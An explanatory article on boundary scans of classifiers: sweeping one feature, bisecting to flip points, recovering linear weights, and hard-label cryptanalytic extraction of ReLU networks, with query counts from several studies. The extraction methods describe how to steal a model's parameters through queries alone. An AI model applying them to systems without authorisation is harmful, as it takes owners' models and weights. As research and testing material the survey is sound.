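# Mapping a classifier's decision boundary by changing one input feature at a time

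## How a boundary scan works

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a program that names a tree's species from its measurements. Training divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each assigned to one class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the class changes. In a boundary scan, a tester locates this surface without changing the model. The tester changes one feature of an input in steps until the class changes, records where this happens, and repeats the process from other starting inputs until the recorded points trace the surface.

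The tester only needs to send inputs and read the answers. An input together with its answer is a query. Software testers have long examined ordinary programs in a similar way, called boundary value analysis. Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022) automated this practice in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* by searching for pairs of inputs that are close together but produce outputs that are far apart. A classifier returns class names, which either match or differ, so the search only has to find where the label changes.

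Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, start from the premise that decision boundaries completely describe a neural network used for classification. This is true for labels, because anyone who knew the whole boundary and the label of each region could predict every label the network assigns. But a scan finds only a finite number of points on the boundary, and it is harder to determine how much those points reveal about the underlying function.

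### Features, scores and labels

A feature is an input variable of a model. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that predicts students' test scores from three features: temperature, humidity and air pressure. A model with d features takes d numbers as input, so each input is a point in d-dimensional space. The small greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers often use to test models have 784 features, one for each pixel.

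A classifier usually computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score as its label. With two classes, one score and a threshold are enough. If the threshold is 0.8, as in an illustration from Google, a score of 0.9 gives the positive class and a score of 0.7 gives the negative class. A person chooses this threshold; it is not learned in training. Some systems show users the scores, while others return only the label, called a hard label. A boundary scan can work with hard labels alone.

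A simple example is a model with two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that every input is a point on the unit square. The model multiplies the two numbers to get a score, then returns label 1 if the score exceeds a threshold of 0.25 and label 0 otherwise. The decision boundary is therefore the curve x1 × x2 = 0.25, which runs from (0.25, 1) to (1, 0.25) and bends towards the origin. Label 1 covers about 40 per cent of the square. The tester knows none of this and can only submit pairs of numbers.

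For models with more than two classes, *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) defines the boundary between classes s and t as the set of inputs x where their scores are equal, f_s(x) = f_t(x). Paiton and colleagues use the same definition. It is slightly too broad because it includes ties that don't affect the label. If the scores at an input are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the first two classes tie, but the model predicts the third class there and everywhere nearby. A tester who sees only hard labels can detect a tie only where the tied scores are also the highest.

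A flip point is a point on the decision boundary. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) uses the term for two-class models whose outputs sum to 1. At a flip point, each output is exactly one half and the prediction is undefined. Queries almost never land on such a point, so in practice a tester finds a short interval whose two ends received different labels. The length of that interval is the tolerance of the measurement.

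### Why the weights must stay frozen

A boundary scan combines queries made at different times, so it maps a single boundary only if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes, stay the same throughout. If the scan runs past a nightly retraining, or the operator swaps in a compressed copy of the model partway through, the tester gets points from two boundaries and cannot tell which points belong to which.

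Even a small change to a classifier can move its decision boundary. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiseleva (2026) studied the effect of quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kiseleva laid a grid over a slice, a two-dimensional cut through the input space, and counted a grid cell as a boundary cell if its corners received more than one label. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed no labels on the test set, but about 43 per cent of the cells that were boundary cells before or after rounding were boundary cells in only one of the two versions. At 4 bits, the network still classified 97 per cent of the test images correctly, but the share of boundary cells found in only one version rose to 97 per cent.

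These percentages overstate how far the boundary moved, because a shift of a fraction of a cell can take the line out of one cell and into the next. Even a shift that small matters for a scan with a fine tolerance. Steady accuracy is poor evidence that a boundary has not moved. Kiseleva also rounded the weights of a larger network to 6 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy fell by less than a third of a percentage point, but the decision changed for 5.3 per cent of unseen images and for 24.5 per cent of images close to the boundary.

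The threshold has to stay fixed too. If an operator raised it from 0.25 to 0.30 in the example, the whole curve would move outwards even though no weight had changed. A tester who cannot inspect the system can at least note the version it reports and, at the end of the scan, repeat some of the earliest queries on either side of a recorded flip.

### The model, its labels and the world

A flip point shows where the model's prediction changes, which readers of a boundary map can easily mistake for where the labelling rule or the real outcome changes. Suppose that in the example x1 is the dose of a weedkiller and x2 is the exposure time, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that label 1 means a dead plant. Plants really die once dose times exposure passes 0.28, but the technician who labelled the training data used a rule of thumb of 0.30. At a dose of 0.6, the technician's rule switches at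 an exposure of 0.5, real plants die from 0.467 onwards, and the model flips at 0.417. A scan of the model finds only the 0.417 figure.

The model and its labels differ because training compares them only at the training examples. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes the ground-truth label, which comes with the data, from the output label, which the model computes, and describes training as an attempt to reduce mismatches between the two. In its example, a program classifies tumours as malignant or benign, and a proportion of concave points above 0.15 might occur only in malignant cases. If the highest benign value in such data were 0.12, every threshold between 0.12 and 0.15 would fit the labels equally well, and a scan would find whichever one training produced.

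Noise in the labels widens the gap between the model's boundary and the rule's. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) labels invented robots by an explicit formula. A robot's features give a score, and the probability that it is labelled "Glorp" is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of 4.2 times that score. A robot with a score of 0.5 gets that label 89 per cent of the time, and one with a score of 1.5 gets it more than 99 per cent of the time. Some training labels near the boundary therefore fall on the wrong side although nobody made a mistake, and a model that fits them too closely can learn a boundary with a different shape from the rule's. Under a second, nearly noiseless rule in the same paper, two groups of foot designs make up 98 per cent of the training sample and four designs never occur, so the labels don't directly constrain the model on those four.

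Labels can also be wrong. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents, sorted into categories such as letter, invoice and scientific publication, that researchers use to compare document classifiers. An audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), found errors in about 10.5 per cent of all labels and 31 per cent of those in the letter category. Of the 3,878 supposed letters that the auditors relabelled, 3,253 were memos. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would classify many memos as letters, and a scan would accurately show the boundary it had learned. The auditors add that their own criteria often leave the difference between a letter and a memo unclear, so there may be no sharp true division between them for a boundary to match.

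Sometimes the label is a proxy for the quantity of interest. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a dataset with no records of rain, which uses photographs of people carrying umbrellas as the label instead. In some cultures, though, people carry umbrellas against the sun. Even if the resulting model works well, a flip point shows where its prediction about umbrellas changes, rather than rain.

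A classifier's boundary can be compared directly with the true boundary only if someone can establish the true class of any input. *Machine Learning of Implicit Combinatorial Rules in Mechanical Metamaterials* (2022) studies engineered materials for which the researchers had both the true class of each design and the network's prediction. They took random walks through the space of designs, starting inside one class, and compared how often the walks were still in that class based on the true classes and on the network's predictions. Similar rates suggest that the two boundaries lie close together, though boundaries in different places could in principle produce the same rates. Comparing flip points, where the class changes, would give a more local comparison.

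### The procedure

With a frozen model and a fixed threshold, the scan itself is short.

1. Choose a base point, an input that supplies the starting values of all features.
2. Pick one feature and move it through its range in coarse steps, with every other feature held at its base value. This series of queries is a sweep.
3. Mark every pair of neighbouring queries with different labels. The boundary crosses the gap between them at least once.
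4. Bisect each marked gap: query its midpoint, keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and continue until the interval is shorter than the chosen tolerance.
5. Move the fixed features to new values and sweep again.
6. Join neighbouring flip points, with line segments if there are two features and with patches of surface if there are more.

In the example, the scan starts at the base point (0.6, 0) and sweeps x2 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The eleven queries return label 0 up to x2 = 0.4, where the product is 0.24, and label 1 from 0.5 upwards, where it is at least 0.30. The label therefore changes between 0.4 and 0.5, and bisection narrows this interval. The first two midpoints, 0.45 and 0.425, have label 1, so each becomes the new upper end. The third, 0.4125, has label 0, so the interval now runs from 0.4125 to 0.425. After ten bisections it runs from 0.41660 to 0.41670. The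 exact boundary is at x2 = 0.25/0.6, or about 0.41667.

Each bisection halves the interval, so an interval of length h shrinks to h/2^k after k bisections. Narrowing it from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten bisections, because 2^10 is 1,024. The sweep and the bisections together take 21 queries, whereas a sweep in steps of 0.0001 across the whole range would take 10,001.

Repeating the sweep at other values of x1 gives these results:

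| Fixed x1 | Coarse steps that bracket the flip in x2 | Flip point in x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | none |
| 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.8333 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6250 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4167 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3125 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2500 |

At x1 = 0.2 the product never exceeds 0.2, so the label is 0 along the entire line. The six sweeps take 116 queries, and the five flip points suggest a falling curve that flattens towards the right. An analyst who multiplied the two coordinates of each flip point would find that the product is always 0.25, though few real models have a boundary this simple.

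Joining the flip points with straight lines adds another error. The line between the flip points at x1 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.6 passes through x2 = 0.5208 at x1 = 0.5, where the true boundary is at x2 = 0.5. This error of about 0.02 is about 200 times the tolerance of the flip points. Another sweep at x1 = 0.5 would reduce it, but further bisection would not.

Finding the boundary takes less work when a system reveals its scores. The usual way to draw it, shown in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) for a model that separates two kinds of star by temperature and surface gravity, is to compute the probability of one class at every node of a grid and have plotting software trace the contour where it equals 0.5. The software estimates where the contour passes between two nodes from how far the probability at each is above or below 0.5. In the product example, the scores at x2 = 0.4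 and x2 = 0.5 are 0.24 and 0.30, so linear interpolation puts the value 0.25 one sixth of the way along, at 0.41667, with no further queries. The interpolation is exact here because the score is linear along the sweep. A hard label shows only which side of the boundary a query fell on, so a tester without scores needs more bisections to locate the boundary more precisely. *Exact Visualization of Deep Neural Network Geometry and Decision Boundary* counts such searches among the usual approximations for drawing boundaries and computes the boundary exactly from the weights for networks built from certain common components.

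### What a single base point can miss

People often explain an individual decision by starting from one input and finding which feature would have to change to flip the decision. In the example, the base point (0.2, 0.2) has a product of 0.04 and label 0. Sweeping x2 with x1 held at 0.2 raises the product to at most 0.2, so the label never flips. The same happens when x1 is swept with x2 held at 0.2. Raising both features to 0.6 gives a product of 0.36 and label 1, but the two sweeps alone would suggest that neither feature affects the label. A model that returns label 0 for every input would produce the same sweep results.

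This failure can occur whatever steps are chosen. A sweep of x2 meets the boundary only if the fixed x1 exceeds 0.25, and a sweep of x1 meets it only if the fixed x2 exceeds 0.25. Neither sweep finds the boundary from a base point with both coordinates at or below 0.25, and these points fill a sixteenth of the square. Over a larger area, only one of the two sweeps finds it. From (0.2, 0.6), for example, a sweep of x1 finds a flip at 0.4167 and a sweep of x2 finds nothing. The formula treats the two features identically, but a reader could wrongly conclude from these sweeps that only x1 matters to the model.

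A sweep that finds no label change shows only that the label stayed the same at the values queried, with the other features held fixed. Such results are common. Paiton and colleagues searched outwards from photographs along random combinations of directions, which is less restrictive than changing one feature. For an ordinarily trained network, the share of these searches that reached a boundary within the range of valid pixel values could be as low as about 40 per cent.

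### The cost of covering the space

Using more base points can compensate for a blind one, and with two features this takes few sweeps. For example, eleven values of x1 require eleven sweeps of x2. The number of sweeps grows exponentially with the number of features. If each of d features takes G values, each combination of values for the d − 1 fixed features defines one grid line along which the remaining feature can vary. Covering all the lines in that direction takes G^(d−1) sweeps and G^d coarse queries. With ten values per feature, three features need 100 sweeps and ten features need a billion. Covering the lines in all d directions multiplies the number of sweeps by d.

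Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, ran into this limit with a plain grid search for boundary points. With two features, a grid of 22,500 points took 28 seconds and yielded 311 boundary points. With ten features and ten values each, the program stopped with a memory error at 745 gigabytes, about the space needed to store ten billion inputs of ten numbers each. A tester can avoid this error by working through the grid one line at a time and storing only the places where the predicted class changes, but the ten billion queries would still take nearly four months at a thousand per second.

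Making each flip point ten times more precise adds only three or four bisections per flip, whereas halving the grid spacing with ten features multiplies the number of sweeps by about 500. A scan of a model with many features can therefore locate flip points to several decimal places and still leave almost all of the input space unvisited. Testers usually settle for base points taken from real data, or for slices through a few features of interest, and the resulting map covers only those places.

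### Where sweeps go wrong

A sweep with coarse steps can miss flips. Suppose a model returns label 1 when x2 is between 0.72 and 0.77 and label 0 elsewhere. A sweep in steps of 0.1 queries 0.7 and 0.8, gets label 0 both times, and misses both flips between them. If the starting offset is random, steps of 0.1 miss a band 0.05 wide half the time. A sweep misses any even number of flips within one step. An odd number greater than one looks like a single flip, and bisection then finds only one of them. A sweep can miss small islands of one label inside another for the same reason. Shorter steps are the only general defence, but no step is short enough to rule out a narrower band. Outside knowledge sometimes helps. For example, raising x2 in the product model can never lower the score, so each sweep contains at most one flip, but a tester can't establish this from the sweep alone.

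A sweep cannot detect a boundary that runs parallel to it, however small the steps. If a model's label depends only on whether x1 exceeds 0.5, for example, a sweep of x2 never crosses the boundary. A sweep can still find a nearly parallel boundary, but a small change in a fixed feature then moves the point where the label flips a long way. In the product example, a change of 0.01 in x1 shifts the flip in x2 by about 0.028 near x1 = 0.3 and by 0.0025 near x1 = 1. Sweeping each feature in turn deals with both cases, because a boundary parallel to one axis crosses sweeps in another direction.

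Categorical features have no in-between values. Google's example is a traffic light, which can be red, yellow or green. A tester can try all three, but there is no midpoint between red and green, and the order in which the software stores them is meaningless. Software often codes categories as whole numbers, which hides this problem. The model will then accept 1.5 as an input, and bisection will return a precise flip point between two colours. Sin and Toutounchian code categories as numbers and do not round them during the search. Afterwards, they usually discard boundary points whose categories differ from those of the person in question. If no points remain, they hold the categories fixed and change only the continuous features, by up to 20 per cent. For a plain sweep, it is simpler to list the categories and scan the continuous features separately under each one.

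Changing one feature at a time can produce unrealistic inputs, because real features vary together. If a sweep starts from a description of a tall adult and lowers the weight while keeping the height fixed, it soon reaches combinations that no real person has. The model still returns a label for them. Karimi and colleagues require their boundary points to resemble real inputs, arguing that a network forms its regions by learning from training data, not from arbitrary points in the space. A flip among impossible inputs is still a real change in the model's output, but it may have no bearing on any case the model will be given.

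Bisection assumes that the classifier is deterministic, meaning that the same input always receives the same label, but large language models usually are not. One wrong label permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. In the example, if the query at 0.45 returned label 0 by chance, the search would continue between 0.45 and 0.5, receive label 1 at every later midpoint and close in on 0.45. Querying both ends of the final interval again exposes this error. If each query has a 5 per cent chance of returning the wrong label, all ten bisections are correct only about 60 per cent of the time. Querying each midpoint five times and taking the majority label raises that to nearly 99 per cent but requires five times as many queries. These estimates are too high near the boundary, where the two labels may come up almost equally often and the flip point can only mean the place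 where they are equally likely. Even a model with no deliberate randomness may give unstable labels there because of rounding errors in the computation.

### Bisecting between two inputs

Some boundary searches use bisection instead of a sweep. They start with two inputs that have different labels and bisect the straight line between them. Sin and Toutounchian do this to find counterfactuals, changed versions of an input that receive a different label. They draw random pairs of correctly classified examples, x_a from one class and x_b from the other, and write each point on the line between them as (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, with α from 0 to 1. The program queries the classifier at α = 0.5, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats this until the interval in α is narrow enough, typically 0.001. This width is a fraction of the distance between the two inputs, so the search locates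 the boundary less precisely when they are far apart.

A search between two points with opposite labels needs no coarse steps, and in a two-class problem it always finds a boundary point. For example, both sweeps from the base point (0.2, 0.2) missed the boundary, but a line from there to (1, 1) crosses it at (0.5, 0.5). The number of features hardly matters. Using a graphics processor, Sin and Toutounchian found nearly 690,000 boundary points for a model with 50 features in about six seconds. However, these points all lie between pairs of known examples, and their number is a poor measure of how evenly they cover the boundary.

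The search cannot link a flip to a single feature. Along the line from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 1), both features rise together, so the flip at (0.5, 0.5) does not show how much each contributed or whether either would have been enough alone. A sweep changes only one feature, so the tester can state exactly which change altered the label. Both methods can miss double flips, where the label changes and then changes back. In bisection, the line between distant inputs may cross several regions, and the search may find only one of the crossings. With three or more classes, the midpoint may also belong to a class that neither end has. The algorithm of Karimi and colleagues then stops and reports failure, because it looks for a point on the boundary between two named classes. A tester who wants any flip can keep either half, since the ends of each half have different labels.

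## Theory: what flip points can recover

Grid scans require too many queries when there are many features, because they use no information about the shape of the boundary. A tester who knows what kind of function the model computes needs far fewer flip points. For a linear classifier, one flip point per feature is enough to recover the whole model. For some neural networks, flip points can in principle reveal nearly every weight, although researchers disagree about how many queries this takes.

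### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and returns label 1 if the score exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent) with more. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how to recover the weights from hard labels by changing one feature at a time, given one input with each label.

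The tester first looks for a feature that affects the label. Starting from the input with label 1, the tester changes its features one at a time to their values in the input with label 0. After the last change the two inputs are identical, so the label must flip at some point, and finding the flip takes at most one query per feature. The versions just before and after the flip differ in only one feature. Lowd and Meek call this pair a sign witness because it reveals the sign of that feature's weight, which is positive if the version with label 1 has the higher value.

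The tester then needs a base point whose score is a known distance from the threshold. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the tester can set the size of the witness feature's weight to 1. The tester bisects along this feature to find a point almost exactly at the threshold. Moving the feature one unit further towards label 0 gives a base point whose score is 1 below the threshold, even though the tester never sees a score.

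From this base point, the tester varies each feature in turn. A change of t in feature i changes the score by w_i × t, where w_i is the feature's weight, so the label flips when w_i × t = 1. The weight is therefore 1/t, where t is the signed change at which the label flips.

Take a model that returns label 1 when x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.25x3 exceeds 3. The tester starts with (6, 2, 4), which has label 1, and (0, 4, 0), which has label 0. Changing x1 from 6 to 0 already flips the label, so x1 is the witness feature and its weight is positive. Bisection puts the flip at x1 = 3, and moving back by 1 gives the base point (2, 2, 4). The sweeps from there return the weights:

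| Feature | Value at the base point | Value at the flip | Signed distance | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| x3 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 0.25 |

With these weights the base point has a score of 2, so the threshold must be 3. The tester has used three flip points to build a model that agrees with the original on every possible input. The original could still have weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 6, since those values would produce the same labels.

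The tester doesn't know in advance how far away a flip is, so Lowd and Meek increase the distance exponentially until the label changes and then bisect. Changing a feature with a weight of zero never flips the label, so the search would never end. They therefore assume a lower limit, δ, on the ratio between the sizes of any two non-zero weights. If the label is the same at distances of 1/δ in both directions, the algorithm sets the weight to zero.

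They prove (Theorem 5.1) that, under this assumption, a tester who has one input with each label can find every weight of a linear classifier with continuous features to within a factor of 1 + ε. The number of queries needed is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The search for a witness takes at most n queries for n features. The number of queries in each later search grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the witness feature's weight and the weight being measured. If the other weights are between 0.001 and 1 times the witness feature's weight, an accuracy of 1 per cent takes about 20 queries per feature: two to find the direction, up to ten doublings and seven bisections. A model with 1,000 features would need about 20,000 queries, whereas a grid scan is already impractical with ten features.

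The theorem assumes that features can take any value. In the example, the flip point for x3 is at 8, which may lie outside its permitted range. The tester can often avoid this by starting closer to the threshold. From a base point 0.1 below the threshold, the flips occur at changes of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4, whose reciprocals are in the same proportions as before. This adjustment isn't possible with yes/no features, and for them even finding out whether a feature matters can be computationally hard.

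The method also assumes that the model is linear, and it returns weights whether or not this is true. In the product model, which returns label 1 when x1 × x2 exceeds 0.25, the sweeps from (0.6, 0.3) flip at distances of 0.233 in x1 and 0.117 in x2, which suggests that x2 has twice the weight of x1. The sweeps from (0.3, 0.6) suggest that x1 has twice the weight of x2. No linear classifier could produce both results, so repeating the sweeps from a second base point tests the assumption with little extra work.

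### Curved boundaries

The boundary normal at a point is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary there. Its components give the relative effect of each feature on the label near that point. If the components are 1 and 3, for example, raising the first feature by 0.03 moves an input as far towards the boundary as raising the second by 0.01. In a linear classifier the normal is the same everywhere, and its components are proportional to the weights. On a curved boundary the normal varies, and the reciprocals of the flip distances give only an estimate of it near the base point.

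A model that returns label 1 inside the unit circle shows how accurate this estimate is. The normal to the circle points directly away from the centre, so at the point on the circle in the same direction as the base point (0.3, 0.9), its second component is 3 times its first. Sweeping x1 from this base point flips the label after 0.136, and sweeping x2 flips it after 0.054. The ratio of the reciprocals is about 2.5, so the estimated normal is about 3 degrees off. From (0.316, 0.948), which lies in almost the same direction but much closer to the circle, the flips come after 0.00227 and 0.00076. The ratio is then about 2.99, and the error in direction is less than a tenth of a degree.

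The error occurs because the two sweeps meet the circle at different points. The reciprocals give the exact normal to the flat surface through all the flip points. Here, that surface is a line cutting across the circle. As the base point approaches the boundary, the flip points move together and the line approaches the tangent. How close the base point needs to be depends on the boundary's curvature.

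A base point nearer the boundary also needs a finer tolerance. An error of 0.0001 in the flip point hardly matters over a distance of 0.054, but it is 13 per cent of a distance of 0.00076. Reducing the error to about 0.1 per cent of that smaller distance takes roughly seven more bisections for each feature. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the tester can't keep bisecting indefinitely.

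A tester who has a point on the boundary must first step off it, because otherwise all the distances would be zero. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) describe the procedure for neural networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The tester makes a small move away from the boundary, finds the distance back to it along each feature, and takes the reciprocals of those distances. This is Lowd and Meek's rule applied locally. For an image with 784 pixels, finding a single normal requires 784 searches.

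### Why bends reveal hidden units

Many neural networks have boundaries that are flat almost everywhere. These networks have layers of hidden units between the input and the final scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and passes the result to the next layer. Otherwise, it is off and passes on zero. This rule is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit switches between on and off where the result crosses zero.

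As long as no unit switches, each score is a linear function of the input, so the inputs at which two scores tie form a flat surface. Where a unit switches, the linear functions change and the boundary usually bends. The boundary therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at these bends. If all the flips lie on one piece, the reciprocals give its normal exactly.

A small network with two features shows what the bends reveal. It has three hidden units:

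- a = max(0, x1 − 1)
- b = max(0, −x1 − 1)
- c = max(0, x2)

The score is 1 − a − b − c, and the network returns label 1 if the score is positive. Its boundary looks like the outline of a plateau. It rises vertically along x1 = −2 to the point (−2, 0), slopes up to (−1, 1), runs level to (1, 1), slopes down to (2, 0) and drops vertically along x1 = 2.

The bends at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) both come from unit c. The line through them is x2 = 0, where c switches, so a tester who has seen only labels now knows that one hidden unit responds to x2 and ignores x1. The normals show that c is on above the line, because x2 affects the label only there. The boundary pieces above the line slope and depend on both features equally, while those below it are vertical.

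The bends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) also lie on a line, x2 = 1, but they come from different units, and no unit switches along that line. The line between them is part of the decision boundary. With two features, a tester can't tell from the positions of two bends alone whether they come from the same unit, because any two points lie on a line. More features make this easier to check. With three features, two flat pieces meet in a crease, and two creases from different units will almost never lie in the same plane.

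### Recovering a whole network from labels

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a method for recovering whole networks. It treats the task as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Earlier methods mostly used the scores, whose slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches. A tester who sees only hard labels can detect this change only on the decision boundary, where it appears as a bend.

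Carlini and colleagues' procedure begins with two random inputs that have different labels. The tester bisects between them to find a flip point, follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends away, and measures the normals on both sides of the bend. In d dimensions, the two flat pieces of the boundary meet in a flat set with d − 2 dimensions, which lies within the unit's switching surface. This surface has d − 1 dimensions, so one bend leaves one dimension undetermined. A second bend from the same unit, elsewhere on the boundary, normally supplies the missing dimension. The tester then knows the unit's weights up to a common factor, which may be positive or negative.

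The sign of this factor determines the side of the bend on which the unit is active. To find the sign, the tester moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend until a unit in a later layer switches. When the target unit is active, its output changes along with the input, so values in later layers tend to change faster and the next bend tends to come sooner. In the reported tests, the difference in speed averaged about 20 per cent. A single comparison can easily give the wrong sign, so the method takes a vote over about 100 bends for some layers and 1,000 for others.

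Once the first layer is known, the tester can compute its output for any input, treat the second layer as if it were the first, and repeat this through the network. Recovering deeper layers takes more bends, because a unit in an earlier layer outputs zero when it is off, and a bend found while it is off gives no information about the weight on its output.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that their method needs only a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time. An earlier hard-label method took exponential time and had recovered networks with at most four hidden units. They assume that the tester knows the number of layers and units and can submit any real numbers as inputs. They also assume that the network uses high-precision arithmetic and consists only of fully connected layers with ReLU units. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in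 the layer before. The method also can't recover a unit that doesn't affect the boundary.

The researchers tested the method on a network with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They recovered the parameters, usually to 18 or more bits of precision, but they took several shortcuts. They computed normals from the network's weights instead of by bisection, and when attacking each layer they assumed they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same unit, which they estimated would have been weeks for a simple version of that step. The experiment shows that the geometry of the boundary contains the information needed to recover the parameters, but not that a tester limited to queries could extract it from a network of that size.

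Recovering the weights still does not fully recover the scores, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same function of the input to each, leaves every label unchanged.

### Units that almost never switch

The method needs at least two bends for every unit, and a unit that never switches produces none. Ito and colleagues argued in 2025 that this undermines the claim that the method scales polynomially. The tester can safely leave out a unit that is always off, because it outputs zero. But a unit that is always on passes a changing value to the next layer, so leaving it out distorts everything the tester recovers afterwards.

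To see how common such units are, Ito and colleagues trained ten 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer, five on MNIST (handwritten digits) and five on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Average accuracies were 94.7 and 84.8 per cent, respectively. They then fed in random inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. In each layer, they identified the unit that was on least often and the unit that was off least often. Both frequencies fell exponentially with depth.

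They also searched for a million bends and found that the number belonging to each unit was closely proportional to the unit's switching probability, 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unit is on. This is 0.5 for a unit that is on half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is off for only one input in a million, so a search that finds the first unit 250,000 times would find the second about once. If the rarest switches become exponentially rarer with each layer, the number of queries needed to find them grows exponentially with depth.

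Collecting more bends from other units doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Ito and colleagues assumed that the tester had missed one always-on unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the weights of units in the tenth. The error shrank at first as they added bends, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but a tester can't change the network's width.

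This evidence comes from random inputs, and the frequencies depend on how the researchers drew them. The original method allows any input, so a tester might find a rare switch sooner by searching for it deliberately. The networks were also much deeper than the one Carlini and colleagues used, which had four hidden layers. The experiments show that random searching is unreliable in deep networks, but they don't prove that every method must take exponentially many queries.

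Ito and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, which they call cross-layer extraction. An always-on unit never replaces its sum with zero, so it behaves like a linear function, and its effect merges with the weights of the next layer. The tester can recover the combined effect from bends in that layer. If several units in a layer are always on, this reveals only which combinations of inputs they jointly pass on, not each unit's weights. That is enough to reproduce the network's labels as long as these units stay on.

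In tests on MNIST networks whose fourth layer contained 1, 2 or 13 always-on units, the remedy recovered these combinations almost exactly. If n units are treated as always on and m as always off, and each behaves otherwise with probability at most ε, the recovered model is right with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. The tests assumed that the bends were measured without error, which is why the authors call both their own method and the original entirely theoretical.

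### Black-box results from 2026

Several groups have since attempted the recovery with queries alone. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the grouping step that Carlini and colleagues had left out of their timings. The original test compares large sets of directions for every pair of bends. Chen and colleagues instead use each bend to derive an approximate weight vector for the unit that produces it, and group two bends together if their vectors are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this cut the grouping time from about 847 hours to about one minute.

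With these changes, they used labels alone to recover weights from an MNIST-trained network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. They recovered the first two layers and 26 units of the third, up to the unknown factor for each unit. The second layer took about 1.8 billion queries and the third about 4.9 billion.

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo, who had raised the objection, extracted four trained networks from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Each network had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. They had trained two on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST. They recovered every unit except those that were off for at least 99 per cent of random inputs. On 100,000 random inputs, the copies gave the same label as the originals between 98.5 and 100 per cent of the time. These inputs were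 random noise, so the figures don't directly measure agreement on the images of digits and clothes that the networks had learned to classify.

The main advance was a new way to find the sign of a unit's weights. The boundary normal contains a component in the direction of those weights only when the unit is on, just as the influence of x2 appeared above the line in the plateau example. The tester already has the two normals at each bend, so comparing them to find the sign needs no further queries. With error-free normals from a larger network, 50 bends per unit gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 units, compared with 337 for the older walking method using the same bends.

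An error like the false pairing in the plateau example also occurs in these networks. In deeper layers, bends from different units often lay on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, so the grouping test wrongly identified that piece as a unit's switching surface. Ito and colleagues reject such candidates by comparing them with the normals already measured.

The scans required many queries for such small models. Each network with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries, and each with six took about 106 billion, or about 7.5 million for each of its roughly 14,000 parameters. At a thousand queries per second, each of the larger scans would take more than three years. Collecting bends used almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend, because each bend requires two normals and each normal requires searches along all 784 features.

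This result doesn't settle the dispute over how the work required grows with depth. None of the four networks had an always-on unit, so the researchers never faced the difficulty described in the 2025 objection, and six hidden layers are far fewer than twenty. They used cross-layer extraction for a related problem, in which a unit in one layer is never on at the places where a unit in the next layer switches. Carlini and colleagues have also added a black-box demonstration, but Ito and colleagues point out that its target was an artificial network with specially constructed weights, which make the signs much easier to find.

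A tester who can see scores has an easier task. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) recovers networks of significant depth from their scores and identifies the limited precision of computer arithmetic as the main obstacle to going further. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use scores, but the tester doesn't need to know the number of layers and units. Their method guesses the width of each layer and detects wrong guesses from patterns in the recovered weights. Carlini and colleagues have suggested that a tester who sees only hard labels could find a layer's width by counting the groups of bends, but no experiment has yet recovered a deep network of unknown architecture from labels alone.

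### Computing the flips from the weights

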